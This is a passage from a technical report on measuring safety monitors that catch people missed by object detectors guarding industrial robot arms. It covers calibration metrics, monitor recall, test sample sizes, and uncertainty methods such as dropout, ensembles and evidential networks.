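Miller and colleagues left transformer-based detectors to future work. The detection transformer (DETR) and its variants output a fixed number of predictions, typically several hundred per image. During training, an algorithm matches one prediction to each real object and treats the rest as background. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024) show that the network therefore learns to give one prediction per object a meaningful score and to push the scores of the others towards zero, even though many of their boxes still fit the object well.

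They derive the best score for a prediction that has a probability P of being the one matched to the object:

score = P / (P + w(1 − P))

Here w is the reduced weight that training gives to background predictions, for example 0.1. At that weight, a prediction with an even chance of being matched should score 0.91, and one with a 2% chance should score 0.17. The derivation assumes a single object and perfect training, so real scores will differ.

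A low score near a person is therefore ambiguous, because it may belong to a spare box for someone the detector has already reported or to someone it has not reported. Park and colleagues warn that a low-confidence "person" could be a picture on a billboard or a real pedestrian whose score was suppressed by training. A monitor can ignore a spare box that lies on top of a reported one, so the ambiguity matters mainly where no reported box covers the same place. Park and colleagues also observed that the gap between the main box's score and the spare boxes' scores narrows when the network is uncertain.

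Evidence of a missed person may fade as the network processes the image. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) reconstructs images from successive stages of DETR. Missed objects gradually disappeared from the reconstructions, while false detections took on features of the wrong class. An analysis of 200 randomly sampled errors supported this pattern. If the pattern holds for people, a monitor connected to an early stage would have more evidence than one that uses only the last stage.

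### How many missed people have a low-scoring box

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in street images from 31 European cities. They repeated the test at several score thresholds, which separates pedestrians who received only a low-scoring box from those who received none. If a detector misses a pedestrian at a threshold of 0.5 but finds them at 0, it must have produced a box that scored below 0.5. The last column below is calculated from the others.

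| Detector | Missed at threshold 0 | Missed at 0.25 | Missed at 0.5 | Share of misses at 0.5 that have a low-scoring box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 85% |
| YOLOv12-S, fine-tuned on pedestrians | 3.4% | 22.9% | 33.6% | 90% |
| YOLOv12-S, general | 5.9% | 19.8% | 31.3% | 81% |
| CSP | 12.6% | 25.1% | 35.8% | 65% |

This share is between 65% and 90% for all eight detectors. Most misses at 0.5 therefore leave a candidate box that a monitor could in principle examine, though a few of these boxes may overlap a pedestrian by chance.

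Finding the right candidates is difficult because most low-scoring boxes are false. In *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018), Hall, Dayoub and colleagues counted the errors of a Faster R-CNN variant on COCO at two score thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 recovered 5,399 objects but added 109,565 false boxes, about 20 for each object recovered.

A threshold that varies with distance could reduce this problem. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) finds that many distant objects are correctly located but score just 0.3 to 0.6, so it lowers the threshold only for distant objects. It treats objects with no box, or only a box scoring below 0.1, as impossible to recover by adjusting the threshold. In a robot cell, this method would help most with people far from the arm, who are in the least immediate danger.

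### Two people and one reported box

Two operators are in the robot cell. The detector reports one with a score of 0.93. The other is half hidden behind the conveyor, and the software discards that operator's candidate box because its score of 0.18 is below the 0.5 threshold. The average confidence of the output is 0.93 and every reported box is correct, but recall is 50%.

Calibration does not reveal the problem. A detector is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the boxes it reports with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure is the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE). It sorts the reported boxes into bins by score and compares average confidence with precision, the share of boxes that are correct:

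D-ECE = Σ (n_j / n) × |confidence_j − precision_j|

In this formula, n_j is the number of boxes in bin j and n is the number of all reported boxes. The formula doesn't count people without a box. Suppose the detector processes 1,000 frames like this one and reports 1,000 boxes, each with a score of 0.93, and 930 of them are correct. The D-ECE is zero, although the detector has found only 930 of 2,000 people.

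Developers can improve calibration after training by fitting a function that converts raw scores into more accurate ones. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, used isotonic regression, which fits a function that never decreases. It reduced the D-ECE of a DETR variant on COCO from 12.8% to 1.3%. The detector's average precision stayed at 44.1%, as expected, since the method changes scores but adds no boxes. When they fitted this kind of function on a different dataset, the D-ECE rose to 14.2%, so a function fitted at one factory could make the scores less reliable at another.

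Average precision does reflect misses, because it summarises precision and recall over the whole range of thresholds. The box scored 0.18 therefore counts towards it, even though the running system discards that box. Kuzucu and colleagues show that average precision is highest when the threshold is zero and the detector outputs many low-scoring boxes. *LFA* (2026), which concerns monitors for driving, notes that averaging over classes can mask individual missed objects in a frame. The paper instead labels a frame as an error if the detector missed any object in it.

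### Measures that count absences

Some measures include a penalty for each missed object. Probability-based detection quality (PDQ), which Hall and colleagues introduced, gives each matched box a quality q, the geometric mean of how well it fits the object and the probability it assigns to the correct class. The total is then divided by the number of matches, misses (FN) and false boxes (FP):

PDQ = Σq / (matches + FN + FP)

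Localisation-recall-precision (LRP) error uses the same denominator but adds up the errors, so lower values are better. A miss or a false box counts as 1, and a matched box counts as a fraction that depends on how badly it fits. Object-level calibration error (OCE), from Park and colleagues, averages over real objects instead of reported boxes. With a single class, an object's error is the squared difference between 1 and its score, and an object without a box has an error of 1.

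The next table applies these measures to the frame with two operators. It assumes that boxes around people fit perfectly and that the false box, on a coat rack, also has a score of 0.18.

| Measure | One operator reported | Both operators reported | Both operators and the coat rack reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-ECE (lower is better) | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| OCE (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
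| LRP error (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 |
| PDQ (higher is better) | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.46 |

D-ECE gives its best score when one of the two operators goes undetected. PDQ improves when the detector reports both, but a single false box is enough to cancel the gain. PDQ and LRP penalize a false box as heavily as a missed person, although in the cell a false box causes a short stop and a missed person may be injured. OCE does not change when the detector mistakes the coat rack for a person, so it gives no indication of needless stops.

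PDQ can also improve while misses increase. In *A Mask-RCNN Baseline for Probabilistic Object Detection* (2019), raising the score threshold from 0 to 0.4 lifted PDQ from 5.73 to 15.58 but also increased missed objects from 7,978 to 10,246. Setting every remaining score to 1.0 gave the highest PDQ, so a good PDQ does not show that the scores are informative. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) notes that PDQ assesses probabilities only for matched boxes and at a single threshold. PDQ is therefore the same whether the hidden operator's discarded candidate scored 0.18 or 0.01.

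*Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) goes further by letting the detector reject a whole image. Its overall score combines the quality of these rejections with accuracy and calibration, measured on both ordinary images and images degraded by effects such as fog or blur. Misses lower the score through LRP. The score is a harmonic mean, so one weak component pulls it down sharply. The best detectors reached only 43.5% on general images and 44.7% on driving images.

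The rejection step can still accept an image in which the detector missed a person. Oksuz and colleagues calculate an image's uncertainty from its three most certain boxes. If the detector reports three workers with scores of 0.93, the uncertainty is 0.07 whether or not it has found a fourth. The images the detector must reject also contain none of the object types it was trained to find, so this part of the test never involves a missed person.

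All of these measures depend on complete annotations. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) re-examined the labels of four common benchmarks and reports that corrected labels reduced the share of objects without an annotation by 50% to 72%. A detector is not penalized for missing a person nobody annotated, and if it finds that person, it is penalized for a false box.

### Which people detectors miss

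Misses do not fall evenly on everyone in view. At a threshold of 0.25, the eight detectors that Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average. The miss rate differed most with hidden body parts:

| Comparison | Average difference in miss rate |
|---|---|
| Ankle, knee or hip hidden rather than visible | +21.1 points |
| Wrist, elbow or shoulder hidden rather than visible | +12.2 points |
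| Eye, ear or nose hidden rather than visible | +4.7 points |
| Legs straight and together rather than apart or bent | +6.8 points |
| Elbows straight rather than bent | +4.9 points |
| Seen from the side rather than from behind | +6.3 points |
| Seen from the side rather than from the front | +3.0 points |

The researchers give the example of pedestrians behind low, wide obstacles such as parked cars. A conveyor hides a worker's legs in much the same way. The differences in pose kept the same direction when the researchers excluded everyone shorter than 110 pixels, so distance alone does not explain them. However, the researchers compared existing street images and did not vary one factor at a time, and a pedestrian with a hidden ankle often has a hidden knee as well.

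Low scores explain part of the disadvantage. For YOLOv12-X, a larger general-purpose model, the gap between pedestrians with legs together and those with legs apart or bent was 4.6 points at a score threshold of 0 and 14.8 points at 0.5. Roughly two thirds of the gap at 0.5 therefore comes from people who had a box that scored below the threshold.

The study is less informative about the crouching worker. Its automatic labels put anyone with a knee bent more than 12 degrees in the same group as people walking, whom the detectors found more easily. If crouching people were harder to find, the average for this group would not show it. A factory would need its own images of workers crouching, kneeling and reaching behind equipment.

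## How can the share of missed people that a monitor catches be measured?

To test a monitor, engineers need recordings in which the detector missed people. They run both programs on the recordings, compare the detector's boxes with the ground truth and sort every case into one of four groups:

| | Monitor raises an alarm | Monitor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Detector missed someone | Caught miss (TP) | Uncaught miss (FN) |
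| Detector was right | False alarm (FP) | Correct silence (TN) |

Monitor recall and the false-alarm rate follow from these counts:

monitor recall = TP / (TP + FN)

false-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)

The share of misses that a monitor catches, called its recall, and its false-alarm rate both depend on the alarm threshold. A monitor usually computes a number for each case, such as one minus the detector's confidence, and raises an alarm when that number exceeds the threshold. A lower threshold catches more misses but causes more false alarms. Researchers therefore often plot recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold and report the area under this curve, known as AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen miss gets a higher number than a randomly chosen correct case. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1.

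AUROC is convenient for comparing methods, but a machine runs its monitor at one threshold. Suppose monitor A catches 80% of misses with no false alarms and ranks the remaining cases at random. The share of misses that monitor B catches rises linearly from 0 to 100% as its false-alarm rate rises from 0 to 20%. Both have an AUROC of 0.90. If a factory tolerates a false-alarm rate of 1%, monitor A catches 80% of misses and monitor B catches 5%.

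### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Recall also gives no indication of how many misses there were. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that do. They give each situation a safety score and a mission score, which estimate how safely and how productively the machine will operate after the detector's output. Averaged over all situations, the measures are:

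- Safety gain (SG): the safety score with the monitor minus the score without it.
- Residual hazard (RH): the safety score with a perfect detector minus the score with the real detector and its monitor.
- Availability cost (AC): the mission score without the monitor minus the score with it.

SG and RH add up to the total hazard of the unmonitored detector. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, simplified the measures for object detection by treating each of n images as a separate case:

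SG = TP / n, RH = FN / n, AC = FP / n

Monitor recall is then SG / (SG + RH). If a detector makes errors in 200 of 1,000 images and the monitor catches 100 of them, SG and RH are both 0.1 and recall is 50%. If a better detector makes errors in only two of the 1,000 images and the monitor catches one, recall is still 50%, but RH falls to 0.001.

Dario and colleagues count an image as wrong if the detector either missed an object or reported one that was not there. A monitor could therefore score well in the robot cell by flagging false boxes around coat racks while catching few missed workers. For person detection, testers should calculate a monitor's recall from missed people alone.

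Papers use "coverage" in more than one sense. Guerin and colleagues explain that in research on selective prediction, where a model may decline to answer, coverage is how much of the input space the monitor accepts. A monitor that never raises an alarm would have full coverage in that sense but zero diagnostic coverage.

### Frames, people or approaches

Suppose recordings from the robot cell contain 100 frames in which the detector missed someone. These frames come from 12 approaches to the arm and contain 150 missed people, counting a worker once for each frame in which the detector missed them. The monitor flags 80 of the frames, which contain 105 of the missed people. In 11 of the 12 approaches, it raises an alarm early enough to stop the arm.

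| Unit | Caught | Total | Monitor recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 80 | 100 | 80% |
| Person in a frame | 105 | 150 | 70% |
| Approach | 11 | 12 | 92% |

The figure per person is lowest because the 20 unflagged frames average 2.25 missed people each, against 1.3 in the flagged frames. The figure per approach is highest because one early alarm is enough for an approach to count as caught, even if the monitor raises no alarm in the other frames. Under ISO 13849-1, 70% and 80% would be low coverage and 92% would be medium, so the choice of unit alone could change the grade.

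The order can also reverse. If many of the 80 flagged frames came too late for the arm to stop in time, the monitor might protect people in only seven of the 12 approaches, or 58%.

A safety claim should count each person's approach to the arm, because each approach is one demand on the safety function. An operator who walks in to clear scrap makes one demand, whether the camera records three frames or 300. The earlier condition m × (1 − r) < L/D also uses demands per hour, so m and r must both refer to approaches. An approach should count as missed if the detector has not reported the person by the last moment the arm can stop in time. That miss should count as caught if the monitor raises an alarm before that moment. If two workers arrive together, testers should count them separately, since the detector might report the worker farther from the arm and miss the nearer one.

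Many published results do not use this unit. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) criticises existing methods because they look for wrong predictions instead of violations of the system's safety requirements. It also requires the warning to come early enough for the system or its user to act.

Guerin and colleagues measured how much the unit matters in a driving simulator. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and an object detector had to trigger the brakes. The monitor stopped the car if the image contrast was too low or if boxes appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. The researchers ran 53 simulations with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and noise, and evaluated them twice:

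| Evaluation | SG | RH | AC | SG / (SG + RH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors per image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 76% |
| Accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 | 50% |

When evaluated on individual images, the monitor caught three quarters of the errors, and its false alarms had little effect. When evaluated on whole runs, it prevented only 50% of the accidents, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. False alarms matter more in the second evaluation because each one stops the car for the rest of the run instead of affecting a single image. The 50% figure is rough because only about eight runs would have ended in an accident without the monitor.

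Comparing outcomes can also show when an alarm does harm. In another test by Guerin and colleagues, a monitor checked possible emergency landing sites for a drone. Rejecting a good site sometimes reduced safety because there was no other safe site. Stopping a robot arm in response to an alarm is usually harmless, but a driverless transport vehicle may drop its load if it brakes sharply.

The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes running tests of this kind by playing the same scenarios with and without the monitor. The difference shows which accidents the monitor prevented and which interventions were unnecessary. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the three measures to a monitor for car perception.

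### Which misses enter the count

The overlap threshold determines which people count as missed. Dario and colleagues require an IoU of 0.7 instead of the usual 0.5 because they want accurate positions. Suppose the detector gives 100 workers no box, and the monitor flags 40 of them. Another 60 workers have boxes with an IoU of 0.6, and the monitor flags 54 of them. The monitor's recall is 40% at a threshold of 0.5 and 59% at 0.7, but the additional catches are mostly people for whom the arm would have slowed anyway.

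Distant people can inflate recall in a similar way, because many of them still have a low-scoring box that a monitor can use. If the test includes workers at the far end of the hall, they may outnumber the few who were close to the arm and had no box. Guerin and colleagues similarly note that, in driving, missing a pedestrian on the pavement is less dangerous than missing one on the road. Testers should therefore use the separation distance to decide, before the test, which positions are relevant.

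The share of missed people that a monitor catches also depends on the detector's score threshold. Dario and colleagues chose 0.695 to maximise the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A designer who cares more about missed people than needless stops would choose a lower threshold. The people whom the detector still missed would then tend to leave weaker evidence for the monitor.

Developers should choose the alarm threshold before they see the test data. If they try 50 thresholds on the test recordings and report the best result, part of that result is luck. In one experiment, Guerin and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor would reject 30% of the training images. This avoids tuning the threshold on test data, but the false-alarm rate in a factory with different lighting could still be far from 30%.

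Making sure that the test misses resemble those in operation is harder. Because real misses are rare, researchers often create them by adding fog, blur or noise to images. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, analyse the same practice for conventional programs, where testers inject faults and count how many a checker detects. They consider it sound for memory errors caused by cosmic rays if the test radiation is stronger than in operation but has the same mix and distribution. No such argument exists for design faults, because the injected faults may have nothing in common with the program's real ones, of which the checker could in principle detect anywhere from 0 to 100%. Similarly, a monitor that catches every miss caused by artificial fog may not catch any that occur because a person is crouching.

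### How many misses a test needs

Suppose a monitor catches every miss in a test. If its true recall is r, the probability of catching n independent misses in a row is rⁿ. To claim a recall of at least r with 95% confidence, testers need enough misses to make this probability 5% or less:

rⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln r

For a recall of 90%, n is 29, because 0.9²⁹ is 0.047. The table gives the numbers for the lower ends of the three coverage bands. The last two columns assume that the detector misses one approach in 1,000 and that there are six approaches an hour, 24 hours a day.

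| Recall to demonstrate | Misses needed if none goes uncaught | Misses needed if one goes uncaught | Approaches needed for the second column | Time to record them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 10 | 6,000 | 6 weeks |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 29,000 | 7 months |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 299,000 | 5.7 years |

In the earlier example, the monitor warned in time in 11 of 12 approaches, a measured recall of 92%. That figure is in the range for medium coverage, but 12 detector misses are only enough to claim with 95% confidence that recall is at least about 66%.

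Better detectors make the test longer. If the detector misses one approach in 10,000, collecting 299 misses takes 57 years. A lower monitor recall might then be acceptable because there are fewer misses to catch, but demonstrating even 90% would take more than five years.

Video seems to offer a way out because it supplies thousands of frames. A worker who crouches for 30 seconds before a camera that records ten frames a second appears in 300 frames, one more than the test for 99% requires. But the frames are nearly identical, so the network will probably miss the worker in all of them, and the monitor will probably flag either all or none. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent observations from k frames per approach and the correlation ρ between them:

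effective number = total frames / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.9, the 300 frames carry about as much information as 1.1 independent misses. Similarly, Dario and colleagues kept all images of a runway together when they divided their landing images for training and validation, because these were too similar to separate. Misses from separate approaches can also be correlated, for example if the same person in the same overalls makes all of them, so a good test needs different workers, shifts and seasons.

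Testing the monitor separately does not by itself reduce the number of approaches needed. The earlier limit for PL d allows one dangerous output in about six million approaches. If the detector misses one approach in 1,000, the monitor must catch 99.983% of those misses to meet this limit. Demonstrating this takes about 18,000 misses, all of them caught, and that many misses occur in about 18 million approaches. Testing the detector and monitor together would take the same number of approaches. Testers save time only if they can produce misses on purpose, in simulation or with staged scenes, and they must then show that these misses resemble real ones.

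### How a better detector can make its monitor worse

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) argue in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* that a developer cannot measure a monitor's coverage once and keep the result when the detector changes. They tested this with a simulated car. If coverage stayed the same, the accident rate would be the rate of hazards that the learned component causes, multiplied by one minus the coverage.

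A single neural network, the controller, set the car's steering and speed from sensor data. The researchers saved it at five stages of training, C1 to C5, and used the same monitor with each. The monitor used conventional software and a separate lidar sensor to track obstacles, compared their distance with the braking distance and applied the emergency brake if necessary.

Each controller drove 2,400 scenarios, made from 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The default traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. The controller first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the same actions with the monitor running, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, because an earlier false alarm could have slowed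 the car and prevented the dangerous situation from arising. Coverage was the number of crashes the monitor prevented divided by the number the controller caused without it, so an alarm that came too late to avoid the crash did not count.

In default traffic, the results were:

| Controller | Crashes per km without monitor | Monitor coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
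| C2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| C3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| C4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| C5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

The monitor made every controller safer. But its coverage was lowest for C5, the best driver. Between C2 and C5, the crash rate without the monitor fell by 42%, while the share of crashes that the monitor failed to prevent rose from 24% to 43%. The two changes almost cancelled out, and the car with C5 crashed slightly more often. The same reversal appeared at every level of traffic:

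| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, C2 → C5 | Coverage, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With twice the vehicles, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both had it. Averaged over all levels, the monitored car had 0.174 crashes per kilometre with C5. A prediction using the coverage measured with C2 would have been 0.107, which is 39% too low.

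The false-alarm rate stayed between 0.4% and 1%. This rate seems to be per simulation step, and there were ten steps a second, so even 0.5% would mean a false alarm about every 20 seconds.

Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common it is. Even at its best, their immature car crashed every few kilometres. They tested five stages of one controller and give no confidence intervals, so the small difference in default traffic could be due to chance. The replay method excludes accidents that braking might cause. Their monitor measured distance rather than the network's reliability, but the explanation for the falling coverage does not depend on the type of monitor.

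Suppose a person detector misses 100 workers in shadow and 20 who are crouching. The monitor catches 90% of the misses in shadow and 10% of the crouching ones. Retraining then reduces the misses in shadow to 10 but raises the crouching ones to 40:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| All misses | 120 | 50 |
| Caught by the monitor | 92 | 13 |
| Uncaught | 28 | 37 |
| Monitor recall | 77% | 26% |

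More workers are in danger even though the detector has improved. Popov and Strigini show that improving a component is certain not to harm the whole system only if the change corrects some failures and introduces no new ones. Retraining a neural network may introduce new failures.

Monitor recall can also fall while the whole system becomes safer. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, trained a simulated robot arm to put a cube in a tray. An unchanged vision-language model (a network that answers questions about images) classified each attempt as a success or failure. In some failures, called hovers, the gripper still held the cube above the tray floor. Training raised the arm's success rate from 66.8% to 97.0% and cut undetected hovers from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts, but the share of hovers that the model wrongly classified as successes rose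 from 31.1% to 50.0%.

The remaining hovers were more often below the tray's rim, which hid the gap under the cube from a low camera. In a separate test, the model accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it. An earlier set of test images did not reveal this weakness because it contained only hovers above the rim in this setting. Guan and colleagues recommend reporting undetected failures both as a share of all attempts and as a share of failures. Their main result comes from one task and one camera position, and part of the shift came from how they updated the controller rather than from learning to succeed.

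### Recall for a particular detector, monitor and workplace

The earlier formula for misses per hour, Σ (d_s × m_s), can be extended to monitor recall. If r_s is the share of misses that the monitor catches in situation s, then:

monitor recall = Σ (d_s × m_s × r_s) / Σ (d_s × m_s)

The workplace determines how often people enter in each situation (d_s), the detector determines what share of them it misses (m_s), and r_s depends on both the monitor and the kind of misses the detector makes. Popov and Strigini conclude that a checker's coverage cannot be defined without assuming a particular component, or a distribution of components, for it to check.

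They also warn against averaging r_s over all demands. In the earlier example of ordinary production, r_s was 90% for the 995 upright people and 10% for the five crouching ones. The average over all approaches is 89.6%, far above the monitor's actual recall of 50%. The difference comes from the covariance between m_s and r_s, which is negative here because the monitor is weakest where the detector misses most. If the covariance were positive, the average would be below the actual recall.

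Guerin and colleagues likewise restrict their measures to one model and one set of operating conditions. Terrosi and colleagues call for reassessing the whole system whenever the learned component changes, which could be impractical for the robot cell. If the developers retrained the detector every month, it would handle about 4,300 approaches between updates and miss about four people. That is too few to demonstrate that the monitor has 90% recall, which takes at least 29 misses.

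## Do confidence scores and ensemble disagreement reveal missed people?

Confidence scores and ensemble disagreement both estimate how uncertain a detector's output is. Some of that uncertainty is data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the image. If steam hides half a worker, more training images would not make the hidden half visible. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from limited training and shrinks as developers add suitable images. A detector trained on few images of crouching people should have high model uncertainty about a worker crouching beside a conveyor, even if the picture is sharp and well lit.

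Steam and unusual postures can both cause misses, so a monitor would ideally measure both kinds of uncertainty, but most methods are designed to capture only one.

### How each method produces a number

The simplest signal is the score. For every candidate box the network computes a number z, which can be positive or negative, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

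A monitor could raise an alarm whenever a candidate scores between 0.1 and 0.5 and no reported box covers the same place. It could also convert the score p into entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit at a score of 0.5 and falls to zero at scores of 0 and 1. In the earlier example, the half-hidden operator's candidate box scored 0.18, which gives an entropy of 0.68 bits. A score of 0.02 gives 0.14 bits.

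*Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) mentions temperature scaling, a way to recalibrate raw scores. Developers divide z by a constant fitted on separate data. With a constant of 2, the operator's score rises from 0.18 to 0.32. The scores of all other candidates change by the same rule, so their order stays the same, and an alarm threshold of 0.32 on the new scale catches exactly the same people as 0.18 on the old one. Recalibration makes a threshold easier to interpret, but it reveals more missed people only if the correction also depends on something besides the raw score, such as the size of the box.

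Predicted box variance needs a change to the network. Kraus and Dietmayer (2019), in *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection*, added four outputs to each box of a pedestrian detector, one variance σ² for each of its position and size values. During training, each value contributes this penalty:

penalty = (error² / σ² + ln σ²) / 2

A large variance reduces the first term but increases the second. The penalty is lowest when σ² equals the network's typical squared error in such cases. If the predicted height of people behind a rack is usually off by 10 pixels, the best σ, a measure of data uncertainty, is about 10 pixels.

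Monte Carlo dropout is meant to estimate model uncertainty. Dropout sets randomly chosen values inside a network to zero during training. Developers normally switch it off in operation, but for Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and process the same image several times. Each pass zeroes different values, so the scores and boxes vary, and the monitor measures how much. Kraus and Dietmayer used dropout in 15 late layers, with a 10% chance of zeroing each value.

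A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. All of them process each image, and the monitor compares their outputs. *How To Effectively Train An Ensemble Of Faster R-CNN Object Detectors* (2023) reduces computation by having several prediction stages share one region-proposal stage. But if the shared stage proposes no region around a worker, every member misses them. Miller and colleagues traced a fifth of Faster R-CNN's misses on COCO to the lack of a suitable candidate.

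Evidential networks estimate uncertainty in a single pass. As *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) explains, they output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible different class probabilities are. In the usual form, the network outputs an amount of evidence e for each class. With only the classes "person" and "background", the two results are:

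score = (e_person + 1) / (e_person + e_background + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (e_person + e_background + 2)

Evidence of 1 for a person and 7 for background gives a score of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.2. Evidence of 19 for a person and 79 for background gives the same score but an uncertainty of only 0.02. The method can thus distinguish a low score based on little evidence from one based on a lot. But if the network processes a crouching worker as bare floor, the background evidence is high and the uncertainty is low, even though the detector has missed a person.

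According to *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026), evidential networks with different estimates of model uncertainty can reach the same training loss, so training alone does not determine the estimate. The anti-UAV paper also cites a problem in object detection, where background outweighs objects so heavily that the standard training losses push confidence in real objects too low.

### What the methods cost

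In *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection*, Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2024) timed EfficientDet-D0, a small detector. Kraus and Dietmayer timed YOLOv3, repeating only the late layers for each dropout pass. In *GroupEnsemble*, Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026) timed only the decoder, the final part of a detection transformer. The three studies used different hardware and networks, so the times are comparable only within a row.

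| Method | Time per image | Time without it | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted box variance | 32 ms | 35 ms | Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 passes | 190 ms | 35 ms | Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 passes of late layers | 257 ms | 120 ms | Kraus and Dietmayer |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 50 passes of late layers | 912 ms | 120 ms | Kraus and Dietmayer |
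| Monte Carlo dropout, 5 parallel decoder passes | 18.4 ms | 10.7 ms | Yang and colleagues |
| Deep ensemble, 5 decoders in sequence | 53.4 ms | 10.7 ms | Yang and colleagues |

Reading or recalibrating a score takes almost no time. Predicting box variance made EfficientDet slightly faster because the additional outputs suited the graphics processor better. The five decoders shared one image encoder and roughly doubled the number of parameters, whereas five complete networks would need five times as many as a single network. The available comparison for evidential outputs comes from particle physics. In *Evidential Deep Learning for Uncertainty Quantification and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Jet Identification* (2025), ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout took ten times as long as an evidential classifier.

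A monitor that takes 190 ms per image could not keep up with a camera that records ten images a second, so it would have to skip images or use faster hardware.

### Calculating disagreement

With several networks, or several dropout passes, the usual formula for disagreement is:

disagreement = H(mean score) − mean of the individual H(score)

This quantity is also called mutual information. The entropy of the mean score contains all the uncertainty, and subtracting the average entropy of the individual scores leaves the part that arises because the networks contradict each other. The table works through the formula for five detectors at one place in the image, in bits:

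| Scores | Entropy of the mean | Mean entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.118 | 0.116 | 0.003 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.10 |

In the top row, one detector finds a worker the others miss, and an alarm set at 0.12 bits of disagreement would catch this. Five scores of 0.05 give zero disagreement, whether the scores are for bare floor or for a worker all five detectors miss. When scores are close to zero, even a threefold difference between them barely changes the disagreement. In the bottom row, all five detectors report the worker at a score threshold of 0.5, yet their disagreement is much higher than for the low scores.

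Kraus and Dietmayer found this pattern in practice. They trained and tested their detector on EuroCity Persons, which has about 47,000 street images and 218,000 labelled pedestrians, and measured disagreement between dropout passes. For the score that indicates whether any object is present, disagreement was very low across the background and highest at the centre of people. It rose with the overlap between a predicted box and a real pedestrian, so correct predictions had higher uncertainty than incorrect ones. They conclude that this is not a practical measure.

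They suspect training causes the problem. Most of each image is background, and the object score is the only output that the network also learns from background, so the network becomes very confident there. A monitor could ignore disagreement where the detector has already reported someone, but it would then depend on the places where disagreement was lowest, and a missed person looks like background to the network.

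YOLOv3 starts from nine preset box sizes. Kraus and Dietmayer found that uncertainty values for different sizes were not comparable, so a monitor would need a separate threshold or correction for each size.

### Matching the boxes of several networks

Kraus and Dietmayer could compare the same grid cell across all passes. Methods that combine finished boxes must first group the boxes that belong to the same person. In *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017), an early use of Monte Carlo dropout for detectors, one pass over an example image produced 9 boxes and 42 passes produced 393.

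Yang and colleagues sort all boxes by score and then go through the list. A box joins an existing group if it has the same class label and an IoU above 0.7 with that group. Otherwise it starts a new one. The spread of the boxes in a group gives the uncertainty of the position, and the final score is:

final score = highest score in the group × (number of boxes in the group / number of networks)

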